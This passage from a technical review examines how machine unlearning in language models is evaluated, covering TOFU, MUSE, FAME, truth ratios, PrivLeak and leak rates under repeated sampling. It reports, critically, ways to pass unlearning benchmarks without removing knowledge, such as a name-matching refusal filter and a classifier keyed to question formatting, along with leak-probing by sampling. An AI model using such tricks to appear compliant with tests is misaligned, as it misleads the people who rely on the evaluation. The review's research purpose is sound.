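The results for Llama 1B suggest that the orderings differ in more than speed, so a slower model would probably not reach the same state if unlearning ran for longer. With gradient ascent, the model that learned refusals third forgot them less than the model that learned them first, but the average log probability of its correct TOFU answers changed much more, by 2.9 against 1.7. In other cases, two models that gave almost the same predictions before unlearning diverged once it began.

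Chance explains the pattern less fully than it explains individual scores. Yu and colleagues repeated the unlearning with four seeds, but only for Qwen 1.5B. The results for each ordering stayed close together for the first few steps and then spread out, so some of the smaller differences in the table may come from the seed.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether order also affects whether a model forgets a reworded answer. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful replies, using all six possible orders of the three replies. They then used gradient ascent on one of the harmful replies. Both harmful replies became less likely than the refusal in two of the orders, but only the targeted one did in the other four. The two were those in which the model had learned the targeted reply first,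 which fits the recency effect.

### Comparing each order with its own retrained model

One objection to the theorem is that each model should arguably be compared with one retrained on the data in the order that model saw it, whether A then B or B then A. The proof shows that two diverging models cannot both stay close to the same fixed model, and it does not involve retraining.

Allowing two targets only delays the failure, because the distance between the targets is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. In the one-weight example, suppose each model's prediction must stay within 0.1 of its target. If the models share a target, at least one must have failed by step 8, when their predictions differ by more than 0.2. If the targets are 0.05 apart, at least one must have failed by step 9, when the difference exceeds 0.25.

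This defence also weakens the result, because gradient ascent run for long enough moves away from every fixed target, whatever the order of training. After 20 steps, the two models in the example predict −6.7 and −4.8, although the correct answer is 1, but no developer would let gradient ascent run that far. Suppose the retrained model predicts 0.3. The first model reaches 0.28 after seven steps and the second reaches 0.36 after eight, so both could come close if the developer knew when to stop, but that requires knowing what the retrained model would predict.

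In the language model experiments, all four models have the same retrained model as their target, apart from differences between seeds, because removing the refusal stage always leaves instructions, TOFU and mathematics in the same order. The four models should therefore have ended in the same place, but they did not. Yu and colleagues never trained the target model, so their results show that the orderings could not all have matched it, but not how far each one was from it.

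Even stopping gradient ascent at exactly the right point may not reproduce the retrained model. Suppose a model with two weights predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and starts from zero with μ = 1. Its training data are a retained example with inputs (1, 1) and answer 3, and a forget example with inputs (1, 0) and answer 6. Training on both gives the weights (3, 0), and retraining on the retained example alone gives (1, 1). The forget example's second input is zero, so gradient ascent on it can change only the first weight. It can reach (1, 0), where the model predicts 1 for the forget example, as the retrained model does. But for the retained example, this model also predicts 1, while the retrained model predicts 2.

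There is only one stage of training here, so the order of training did not cause the failure. Reaching (1, 1) requires information about the retained example. Guo and colleagues' method for linear models gets this information from the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. Local methods don't use it, which limits them more fundamentally than not knowing the order of training.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones, a comparison missing from the language model experiments. In most runs, gradient ascent either barely changed the original models or badly damaged them. Some runs did forget ten random images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which a developer could not have identified without the retrained models.

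### What the theorem leaves out

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for removal during training, and certified methods with stronger access to the data or the model. These exclusions cover all the exact methods described earlier and many practical versions of gradient ascent, which also use retained data.

Unlearning can still fail when it uses retained data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also tested alternating gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained images. This did better on some forget sets, but one of the successes took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data. They also prove that, in a simple classifier with related forget and retain examples, combining the two kinds of training can leave the model further from the retrained one than it was at the start. For some sizes of forget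 set, stopping early does not help.

Yang and Yeung's experiments support the same conclusion for language models. They compared each unlearned model with its own retrained model, which had followed the same training sequence. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, both with retained data added, ended about 5 to 7 away from the retrained model, even after a search over 32 settings. Two methods that used the model from before it learned the facts ended about 2 to 4 away. One trains the model to imitate that earlier version on the forget set. The other trains a copy of the earlier version on the forget set alone and subtracts the resulting change in weights.

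These distances were measured only on the wordings used in training, so they make some methods look better than they are. When Yang and Yeung tested new wordings, they found signs of remaining knowledge in 77 to 87 percent of the models from the two ascent methods and the imitation method. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) proposes an unlearning method built around saved earlier copies of the model, but standard methods typically did worse when they were run on an earlier copy and the change was carried over to the final model than when they were applied to the final model directly.

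The order of training may be partly recoverable from the model itself. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn. A simple classifier could then use the model's activations to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90 percent accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This suggests that mixing the data later does not fully erase the effect of the original order. An unlearning method might use such traces to estimate a model's history, but the experiment did not test this.

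Yu and colleagues conclude that a method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: ignoring the training history, using only forget-set gradients, and achieving retrain equivalence. The two-weight example suggests that using the training history would often not be enough to achieve retrain equivalence from forget-set gradients alone. Even given the order of the stages, a method with no information about the retained data could not determine how to change the second weight.

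### Specifying the order

The definition of the retrained model can take the order of training into account. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* defines it as the model that would result from repeating the training stages in their original order without the unwanted ones. Each stage uses the same kind of penalty as in Yu and colleagues' theorem, which keeps the weights near their previous values. Under this definition, two models with different training histories can have different targets, and a method can be proven to produce a model close to the right one.

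The simplest method there relies on later training to weaken the influence of earlier stages and adds noise to hide what is left. When the loss is convex, the bound on a stage's remaining influence shrinks by a factor of λ/(μ + λ) with each later retained stage, where λ is the strength of the penalty and μ here is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the two are equal, the bound halves each time. Recent stages therefore need the most noise, which resembles the recency effect but has a different cause.

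A more accurate method stores the weight change and approximate curvature from each stage. In a test with 30 stages of image classification, its final weights were at a distance of about 0.009 from the retrained model's, compared with 0.084 for the simple method, and it took less than a third as long as retraining. The order of the removal requests also affected the error. With one way of approximating the curvature, the final error was about twice as large when requests reached back to older stages as when each covered only stages learned since the last request. The test changed only about 420,000 weights on top of a fixed pretrained network, so it was very different from a test on a full language model.

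For a commercial language model, leaving out a stage is harder to define. Developers often collect preferred answers by showing people the outputs of an earlier version of the model. If that version had trained on the forget set, a rerun without that data would produce different outputs, and people would choose different answers. The developer must decide whether the retrained model should use the old answers or new ones. Reusing the old answers is cheaper and easier to reproduce, but they may carry some of the forget set's influence into the retrained model.

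## Scoring outputs against a model that never saw the data

Few testers can afford to repeat pretraining without the data, so they choose cases in which a comparison model is cheap to make, or they estimate what such a model would output. They then score the unlearned model's answers against the actual or estimated outputs. A good score can still be misleading if the comparison model is unsuitable or the score misses important differences.

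### Where the comparison model comes from

One solution is to invent the facts and add them by fine-tuning, as TOFU does. The facts have to be hard to guess. When Maini and colleagues first let GPT-4 make up 50 authors freely, it gave most of them birth years between 1970 and 1980 and often used words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles. A model trained on some of these authors could have guessed a lot about the others. For the final version, the researchers specified details such as birthplace, birth year and genre before GPT-4 wrote the answers.

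*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 1,000 fictional actors and film directors, with 20,000 questions split equally among English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. One version of the test removes whole people, and another removes single facts, such as a phone number, but keeps the rest of the person's biography.

Savelli and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic biographies may not capture the variety of real requests. The model also learns the invented facts at the very end of training, and Yu and colleagues found that when a training stage occurs affects how easily a method can undo it. A good result on TOFU or FAME is therefore only weak evidence that a method will work on facts learned in pretraining.

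In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC articles published after August 2023, which were too recent for the model to have seen. They trained one copy on both the forget and retain articles, and another on the retain articles only. Their second test uses the Harry Potter novels and a base model whose pretraining data did not include them. The retain set for that test is a fan encyclopedia about the series, so a model trained only on it still learns much of the plot.

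News articles become unsuitable for testing newer models, which have probably trained on them. Testers must either keep using an old model or collect new articles. They also still add the unwanted text through fine-tuning, as in TOFU.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a much closer comparison for knowledge acquired in pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models are public, so a tester can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one.

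The filtered models are not exact retrained models, because the researchers filtered by topic and chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. Some of these were harmless biology, so an unlearned model that matched the filtered one would have lost harmless material too. The researchers also repeated some of the remaining text in training to reach the same total number of tokens.

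Multiple-choice questions also make the models hard to compare, because a model can choose the right answer without knowing the subject. On the standard biology test, always choosing the longest of the four answers is right 46 percent of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others.

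### Estimating what a retrained model would output

The remaining option is to estimate the retrained model's outputs. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call the need for such estimates the "missing targets" problem. Each forget example has its own target, which is the loss it would have under the retrained model. For some examples, the target is close to the loss under the original model. For instance, a model could learn from other books how to continue the Harry Potter line "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more".

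*Attribute-to-Delete* proposes estimating the targets with a method called datamodel matching. A datamodel is a formula that predicts a model's output on one input from the list of examples the model trained on, usually by adding up a contribution from each example. Subtracting the forget set's contributions gives an estimate of the retrained model's output, and the developer then trains the original model to match that estimate. The estimate may be wrong, and fitting the formula requires many training runs on different subsets of the data, or an approximation of those runs, which is much easier for small image classifiers than for language models.

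FAME's results support testing the original model on comparable facts that it never saw, which takes less compute than retraining a model. FAME's main score, SacreBLEU, measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares the original model's score on facts that it never saw with the retrained model's score on the forget set.

| Model and test | Original model, facts it never saw | Retrained model, forget set |
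|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, whole people | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Llama 1B, single facts | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3B, whole people | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3B, single facts | 29.9 | 29.6 |

The two never differ by more than a point, so a tester could have estimated the average target without retraining. This works because the same procedure generated all the biographies. However, an average does not give the target for any particular question.

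### The truth ratio

A tester could simply compare the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to the correct answers. But these probabilities vary between retrained models with different random seeds, and training on one wording of an answer makes that wording especially likely. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the probability of a true answer with the probabilities of false ones. For each question q, the truth ratio is

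R = [average over wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is the correct answer reworded, each â is one of five similarly phrased wrong answers, and |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. GPT-4 wrote both the rewording and the wrong answers. For example, the correct answer gives Carmen Montenegro's main genre as historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives it as romance. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so longer answers are not at a disadvantage. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.0016 counts as 0.2, because 0.2⁴ = 0.0016.

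Suppose the original model gives a reworded "Brussels" answer about Evelyn Desmet an average probability of 0.60 per token, and answers naming the wrong cities 0.15. The truth ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the model strongly favors the correct answer. A model retrained without the data about her might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9, which is slightly below 1 because her surname makes Brussels a good guess. The target for each question is the retrained model's ratio, which need not be 1.

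### Turning truth ratios into a p-value

TOFU's "forget quality" score compares the truth ratios of the two models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

1. The tester calculates the truth ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model.
2. For each possible value x, the tester finds the share of each model's ratios that are at or below x.
3. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares at any x. If 40 percent of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5, compared with 20 percent of the retrained model's, D is at least 0.20.
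4. The tester converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

With n questions per model, the p-value is roughly 2·exp(−nD²) when it is below about 0.5. Maini and colleagues take a high p-value as a sign of strong forgetting and use the conventional threshold of 0.05. The sizes of TOFU's three standard forget sets greatly affect the result.

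| Forget set | Questions | Gap needed to fail at the 5% level | p-value for a gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 authors (1% of the data) | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 authors (5%) | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| 20 authors (10%) | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 |

The same gap of 0.20 between the two models passes easily with 40 questions and fails badly with 400. A high p-value means only that the test did not find a difference, and a test with few questions can detect only large differences. Forget quality is a p-value, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean that a method removed 99 percent of the data's influence. It would help if researchers also reported the gap itself, D, which testers can compare between forget sets of different sizes.

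Maini and colleagues compared their three retrained models with the base model before any fine-tuning, when it had never seen any of the invented authors, and got p-values of 0.0031, 0.0297 and 0.165. If the comparisons used 400, 200 and 40 questions, the gaps were about 0.13, 0.15 and 0.25, so the only comparison that passed had the largest gap. The base model probably failed the other two because, unlike the retrained models, it had not learned from other invented authors how such answers usually look. A comparison model therefore needs to have had the rest of the training, without the forget set.

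### What a passing p-value can miss

The test tends to be too lenient. Its formula assumes that the two models answered separate samples of questions, but in TOFU they answer the same ones. The models' ratios tend to rise and fall together from question to question, so chance gaps are usually smaller than the formula predicts. This may partly explain why TOFU's three retrained models had p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another on forget-set questions.

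The test also does not account for which question produced which ratio. Suppose the retrained model has a ratio of 0.5 on every question about birthplaces and 1.5 on an equal number of questions about books, and the unlearned model has the reverse. The two distributions are identical, so D is 0 and the p-value is 1, although the models' ratios differ on every question. Comparing the models question by question would reveal this, but the tester would need several retrained models to know how much difference is normal.

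A badly damaged model can pass too. If it produces gibberish, it may give true and false answers similarly low probabilities, and its truth ratios may resemble the retrained model's. But a model with random weights failed on all three forget sets, so damage does not guarantee a pass. TOFU therefore pairs forget quality with "model utility", which combines three scores each for the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts. It uses the harmonic mean of the nine scores because one very low score reduces it much more than it reduces the ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

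### Scoring recited text and knowledge

MUSE evaluates an unlearning method on six criteria. The person asking for removal wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it or reveal that the text was in the training data. The developer wants the model to keep its other knowledge, and wants the method to work for large forget sets and repeated removal requests.

To test recitation, the tester gives the model the start of a passage it was meant to forget and compares its continuation with the real one. To test knowledge, the tester asks questions whose answers appear in the passage. Both tests are scored with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Wrong answers can therefore get partial credit. For example, if the correct answer to a question about who will moderate an online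 event is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks", the answer "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" matches two words out of four and scores 50 out of 100.

| Model | News: recited text | News: knowledge | Harry Potter: recited text | Harry Potter: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 |

The retrained model scores well above zero, partly because it can predict common phrases and guess some answers. An unlearned model should score about the same, so a score of 0 clearly indicates over-forgetting. MUSE nevertheless marks lower scores as better on both measures, so a model that can no longer produce a sentence gets a perfect result. Small differences from the retrained model's scores mean little, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its knowledge score on the news articles runs from 26.8 to 39.5.

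### Measuring over-forgetting with membership inference

MUSE's privacy score, PrivLeak, can detect both too little and too much forgetting. It uses a membership inference test called Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, for example the least likely 20 percent. A text that the model trained on usually contains fewer very unlikely tokens. PrivLeak applies the test to the forgotten articles and to held-out articles, which neither the unlearned model nor the retrained model trained on. Because MUSE divided the news articles at random, the two groups should get about the same scores from a retrained model.

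The test result is an AUC, a number from 0 to 1. In MUSE, it is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen held-out one. This is the reverse of the usual convention, and it is clear only from the reported values. On the news articles, the AUC is close to 0 for the original model, which finds nearly every forgotten article more familiar, and 0.47 for the retrained model. PrivLeak is the relative difference from the retrained model:

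PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

| AUC of unlearned model | Calculation | PrivLeak | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | (0.20 − 0.47) / 0.47 | −57% | The forgotten articles are still too familiar |
| 0.47 | (0.47 − 0.47) / 0.47 | 0% | The model matches the retrained one |
| 0.80 | (0.80 − 0.47) / 0.47 | +70% | The forgotten articles have become too unfamiliar |

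Over-forgetting is a privacy problem because an outsider can infer that an article was in the forget set if the model assigns it a much lower probability than comparable new articles. An unusual refusal can reveal a removal in a similar way.

The sign of PrivLeak depends on how the tester defines AUC. In FAME, a high AUC means that the forgotten data looks like training data, so the original model scores about 0.9 and the retrained model about 0.5. Under that convention, the model in the first row of the table would have an AUC of 0.80 and the retrained model 0.53, which gives a PrivLeak of +51 percent instead of −57. MUSE's own results include a score with the wrong label. The Who's Harry Potter method scores +109.6 on the news articles, which means severe over-forgetting but is labelled as the opposite. Readers can tell which convention a score uses by checking whether the original model's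 AUC is near 0 or near 1.

A PrivLeak of zero does not guarantee that each article is safe. Suppose half the forgotten articles are more familiar to the model than any held-out article, and the other half are less familiar than any held-out one. The AUC is 0.5 and PrivLeak is only about 6 percent, yet an outsider could identify every forgotten article by its extreme value. Georgiev and colleagues show how such a mixture can arise. They tracked individual examples while running an unlearning method called SCRUB and found that the examples reached their targets at different times and then overshot them, so no single stopping point suits them all.

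Different scores can also support opposite conclusions about the same model. In FAME, a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reply "I don't know" about the people it was meant to forget. Its answers scored 0.1, far below the retrained model's 29.2, which suggests over-forgetting. But its membership inference score was 0.91, close to the original model's 0.94 and far from the retrained model's 0.50, which means the old answers could still be identified as training data.

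Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested how well such scores detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on TOFU's forget-set facts in various forms and 30 on similar data without them, then measured how well each score separated the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the truth ratio reached 0.95, four membership inference scores reached 0.81 to 0.93, and ROUGE reached 0.79. The truth ratio is therefore a good choice for detecting knowledge, although several of these scores can change a lot when someone rewords the questions or compresses the model.

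### The first results

The first methods tested on TOFU did badly. Maini and colleagues tried four, including gradient ascent alone and gradient ascent combined with training on retained data. On the smallest forget set, none reached a p-value of 0.05. On the larger sets, some did, but only after the models had lost most of their other abilities. When asked about an invented author's plans, one model began a sentence about a successful series and then repeated the word "running".

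MUSE's first results, also from 2024, included failures in both directions. The table gives some of the scores for the news articles.

| Model | Recited text | Knowledge of forgotten articles | PrivLeak | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
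| Negative preference optimization with a penalty for changing predictions on retained articles | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Subtracting the weight changes from extra training on the forget set | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |

Gradient ascent came close to the ideal PrivLeak only because it destroyed the model, which then predicted forgotten and held-out articles equally badly. Adding training on retained articles brought the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles almost level with the retrained model's. But the model had clearly over-forgotten on recited text and privacy, which the knowledge score alone would not have revealed. Subtracting weight changes did almost nothing. Models also lost more retained knowledge when the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when one unlearning request followed another.

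Results on TOFU improved quickly. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracted its predictions from the original model's. They reported forget quality of 0.99, 0.73 and 0.48 on the three forget sets, with no loss of model utility. These scores are p-values, and the lowest belongs to the closest match, because 0.48 with 400 questions corresponds to a gap of about 0.06, whereas 0.99 with 40 questions corresponds to a gap of about 0.10. The unlearned model's answers also overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the retrained model's did, at 41 to 43 compared with 38 to 40.

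These p-values are probably too favourable, because the researchers reported each method's results from whichever of ten passes through the data had the highest forget quality. A developer without a retrained model could not make that choice. Under the same procedure, gradient ascent scored 0.40 on the smallest forget set, where Maini and colleagues had never seen a Llama model exceed 0.01. The comparison also shows why forget quality needs a second score. On the middle forget set, negative preference optimization got a p-value of 0.68, but the resulting model's answers about retained authors had an overlap of 25 with the correct answers, compared with 98 for the original model.

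### What methods score now

Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods the same number of tuning attempts on TOFU and chose the settings without using a retrained model, as a real developer would have to. They then scored the resulting models alongside a retrained one. A higher forgetting score means less knowledge of the forget set remains. The privacy score comes from four membership inference tests.

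| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with training on retained data | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO matched the retrained model on forgetting and utility but not on privacy. Gradient ascent had by far the highest forgetting score and almost the worst possible privacy score, which is typical of over-forgetting.

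The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so a higher forgetting score always raises it if the other two stay the same. A model that had forgotten too much, with 0.60 for forgetting, 0.90 for privacy and 0.99 for utility, would have a combined score of 0.79, well above the retrained model's 0.58. The privacy score only partly corrects for this. Dorna and colleagues found that other ways of combining the scores gave very different rankings. Measuring each method's distance from the retrained model would avoid rewarding excess forgetting.

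*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) scores methods mostly by how far the unlearned model's ROUGE scores are from the retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and test data. It combines the three gaps into a "Tug-of-War" score, which is usually the product of one minus each gap. Gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. For the same size of gap, forgetting too much would lower the score as much as forgetting too little.

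Other recent work still aims to reduce the probability of the forgotten answers to zero. *BLADE* (2026) reports that only its own method and PDU reduced this probability to 0.01 or less on all three TOFU forget sets while keeping the model useful. If this is TOFU's usual average per token, a model retrained without the data would almost certainly score much higher, because it can predict the ordinary words in an answer. The result is good evidence of suppression but may also be a sign of over-forgetting. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that small models are especially prone to over-forgetting. On a larger model, Llama3-8B, the paper's method raised average scores for forgetting and retention on TOFU from about 0.75 to about 0.90.

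Privacy scores have improved much less. In *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), the best method kept 99.85 percent of the original model's utility on TOFU but reduced PrivLeak by only 3.0 percent and a second membership inference score by 5.3 percent. Most other methods that preserved utility barely changed either score. Another method reduced utility to zero and made both privacy scores worse, so even making a model useless does not reliably hide what it was trained on.

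Researchers still don't agree on a standard set of scores, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), for example, checks whether the model's answer logically implies the correct one, runs a newer membership inference test, and measures how much leaks when the model answers 64 times with some randomness. Repeated answers can reveal a forgotten fact that the model gives only occasionally, which a test of its single most likely answer would miss.

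Some methods may hardly change the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran 12 methods and found that most runs on TOFU and on MUSE's news articles left the model's predictions and internal sensitivity to the text almost unchanged. They point out that this could be correct when the goal is example removal, which sometimes requires little change. But if the model had learned TOFU's authors well, it would more likely mean that the method had failed. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the original model's answers about the forget-set authors had an overlap of 95 to 99 with the correct ones, compared with 38 to 40 for the retrained model, so a model that hardly changed would still be far from the retrained one.

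## Why matching outputs do not show that the data is gone

Any test of outputs uses a limited number of prompts, but unlearning is meant to hold for every prompt that someone might enter. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of only ten tokens, although most of them are gibberish. A model that matches the retrained model on every test prompt can still differ from it on others, so testing outputs can reveal a difference between the two models but can't rule one out.

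### Passing a test with unchanged weights

A model that has unlearned nothing can pass an unlearning test if a filter designed for that test blocks its answers. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) left a model's weights alone and added a program that replaced the answer with a fixed refusal whenever a TOFU question or answer contained the full name of an author to be forgotten. The program blocked every question in the two smaller forget sets and 99.7 percent in the largest, and it never interfered with an answer about a retained author. The one question it missed gave only the author's last name. A user who asked about "the Belgian author Desmet" might get past the filter in the same way.

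TOFU's forget-quality score would detect this filter, because a retrained model does not answer every question about an author with the same refusal. A filter that gave plausible invented answers instead would be much harder to detect from its replies.

A classifier can also pass a test by recognising the format of its questions. The system of Liu, Wang and colleagues uses a classifier to pick out prompts on the removed subject, then corrupts those prompts. Thaker and colleagues examined its first version on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The testing software began every question with a phrase that named its topic. The topics of the harmless questions generally included the word "college" and those of the hazardous ones did not, so the classifier could separate them perfectly. Without that phrase, the classifier was right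 37 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Thaker and colleagues then trained their own classifier on half the test questions. It reduced accuracy in hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.7 percent on the other half. RMU, which changes the weights, reduced it to 31.2 percent, almost the same score, although the classifier left the model's weights unchanged. When the researchers trained the classifier on articles about the same subjects instead, it failed to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones.

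### How many prompts, and of what kind

A tester can estimate an upper limit on how often a model leaks, as long as they draw the prompts at random from the kind of prompts that the claim covers. If a share p of such prompts produces a leak, the chance of seeing no leak in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees no leaks in 300 prompts can therefore be 95 percent confident that the leak rate is below about 1 percent.

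| Prompts tested without a leak | Highest leak rate at 95% confidence | Possible leaks in a million such prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions. Even a perfect result on all of them would be weak evidence about a service that handles millions of prompts.

The limit applies only to the kind of prompt that was tested. Three hundred clean answers to English questions are no evidence about Spanish ones, and the difference can be large, as with the bacterial secretion question that produced gibberish in English but a correct answer in Spanish. Qiu and colleagues report that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others and can even reinforce harmful content in them. A question in the middle of a long conversation, or one attached to a document, may also be a different kind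 of prompt. Researchers rarely sample benchmark questions at random and instead write them to a pattern, so strictly the limit does not cover the questions that real users would ask on the same subject in the same language.

### One answer or many

The same arithmetic applies to repeated answers to a single question. Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and gives the same reply every time. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability. If "Brussels" has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each sampled answer about Desmet's birthplace, greedy decoding almost certainly won't produce it. The chance that it appears at least once in 100 sampled answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

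In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed estimating the whole distribution of answers. The tester samples multiple answers to a question, counts the leaks, and calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next answer will leak. The researchers applied this to the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. With sampling, the upper limit was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. The limit is always higher than the observed rate, and the gap is larger with fewer samples, so the true leak rate for some of those questions may be well below 10 percent.

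Limiting the estimated risk of a partial leak takes more samples than doing so for a yes-or-no leak. When the score measures how much of an answer the model reveals, Scholten and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a reply reveals more than a given share. They take the proportion of samples that did so and add √(ln(1/α) / 2n), where n is the number of samples and 1 − α is the confidence level. With 1,024 samples and 95 percent confidence, this adds 3.8 percentage points, so the limit can't fall below that even if every sample is clean. For a yes-or-no leak, 1,024 clean samples give a limit of 0.3 percent. They also found pairs of unlearning methods with identical greedy scores on a TOFU question but very different distributions over 1,024 sampled answers.

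The proposed remedy is to train the model to give less varied answers on the forget set, which reduces the chance that an unlikely answer leaks the data. But this also makes the model behave less like one retrained without that data, which would probably name several different cities if asked repeatedly where an unfamiliar author was born.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a persistent user could learn. Its score is the expected amount leaked by the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each sample either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, the score is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. To estimate it, a tester can draw more than k samples and average over every set of k. If 2 of 200 samples leak, the chance that a random 64 include at least one leak is 1 − (136 × 135)/(200 × 199), or 54 percent.

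On TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP, leaks rose sharply with k, the number of answers sampled, for nearly all the existing methods tested. One reason is that a single unlikely token can lead the model to produce the rest of an answer. In one example, greedy decoding did not choose the first digit of a number of years, but once sampling had produced that digit, the model assigned high probability to what followed. The methods' ranking mostly stayed the same as under greedy decoding, so a single answer can be adequate for comparing methods even though it greatly underestimates how much each one leaks.

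A leak count also needs to be compared with the retrained model's. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, a news article reports that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, will be renumbered 669. The retrained model, which never trained on the article, gave the correct number in at least one of 64 samples, perhaps because 669 is close to the old number.

The number of samples affects how easily a test can distinguish two models. Suppose a retrained model gives the right answer 1 percent of the time and an unlearned model 2 percent. In 64 samples, the retrained model has a 47 percent chance of giving the answer at least once, compared with 73 percent for the unlearned model. In 500 samples, both chances are above 99 percent, so checking whether the answer appears no longer distinguishes the models.

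Reisizadeh and colleagues' method adds the model's most revealing answers to the forget set and continues training. On TOFU, it produced almost no leaks in 128 samples. But a model that guessed Brussels from Desmet's surname 2 percent of the time would have a 92 percent chance of naming it at least once in 128 samples, so a result of zero may indicate over-forgetting. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) makes the more useful comparison, with a retrained model. Its method uses auxiliary models to alter a model's predictions while it answers, and the version that trains these alterations into a model matched the retrained model on TOFU under repeated sampling.

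Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that sampling many answers still covers only the prompts in the test. People who deliberately search for leaks are likely to find more of them the longer they search. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the success rate of such searches on three image models did not level off within the number of attempts tried.

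### Harmless changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary English questions on a benchmark's own subject were enough to undermine its results, without any deliberate search. Their findings cast doubt on much of the research at the time, since the benchmarks TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 percent of the 72 papers they surveyed from that year.

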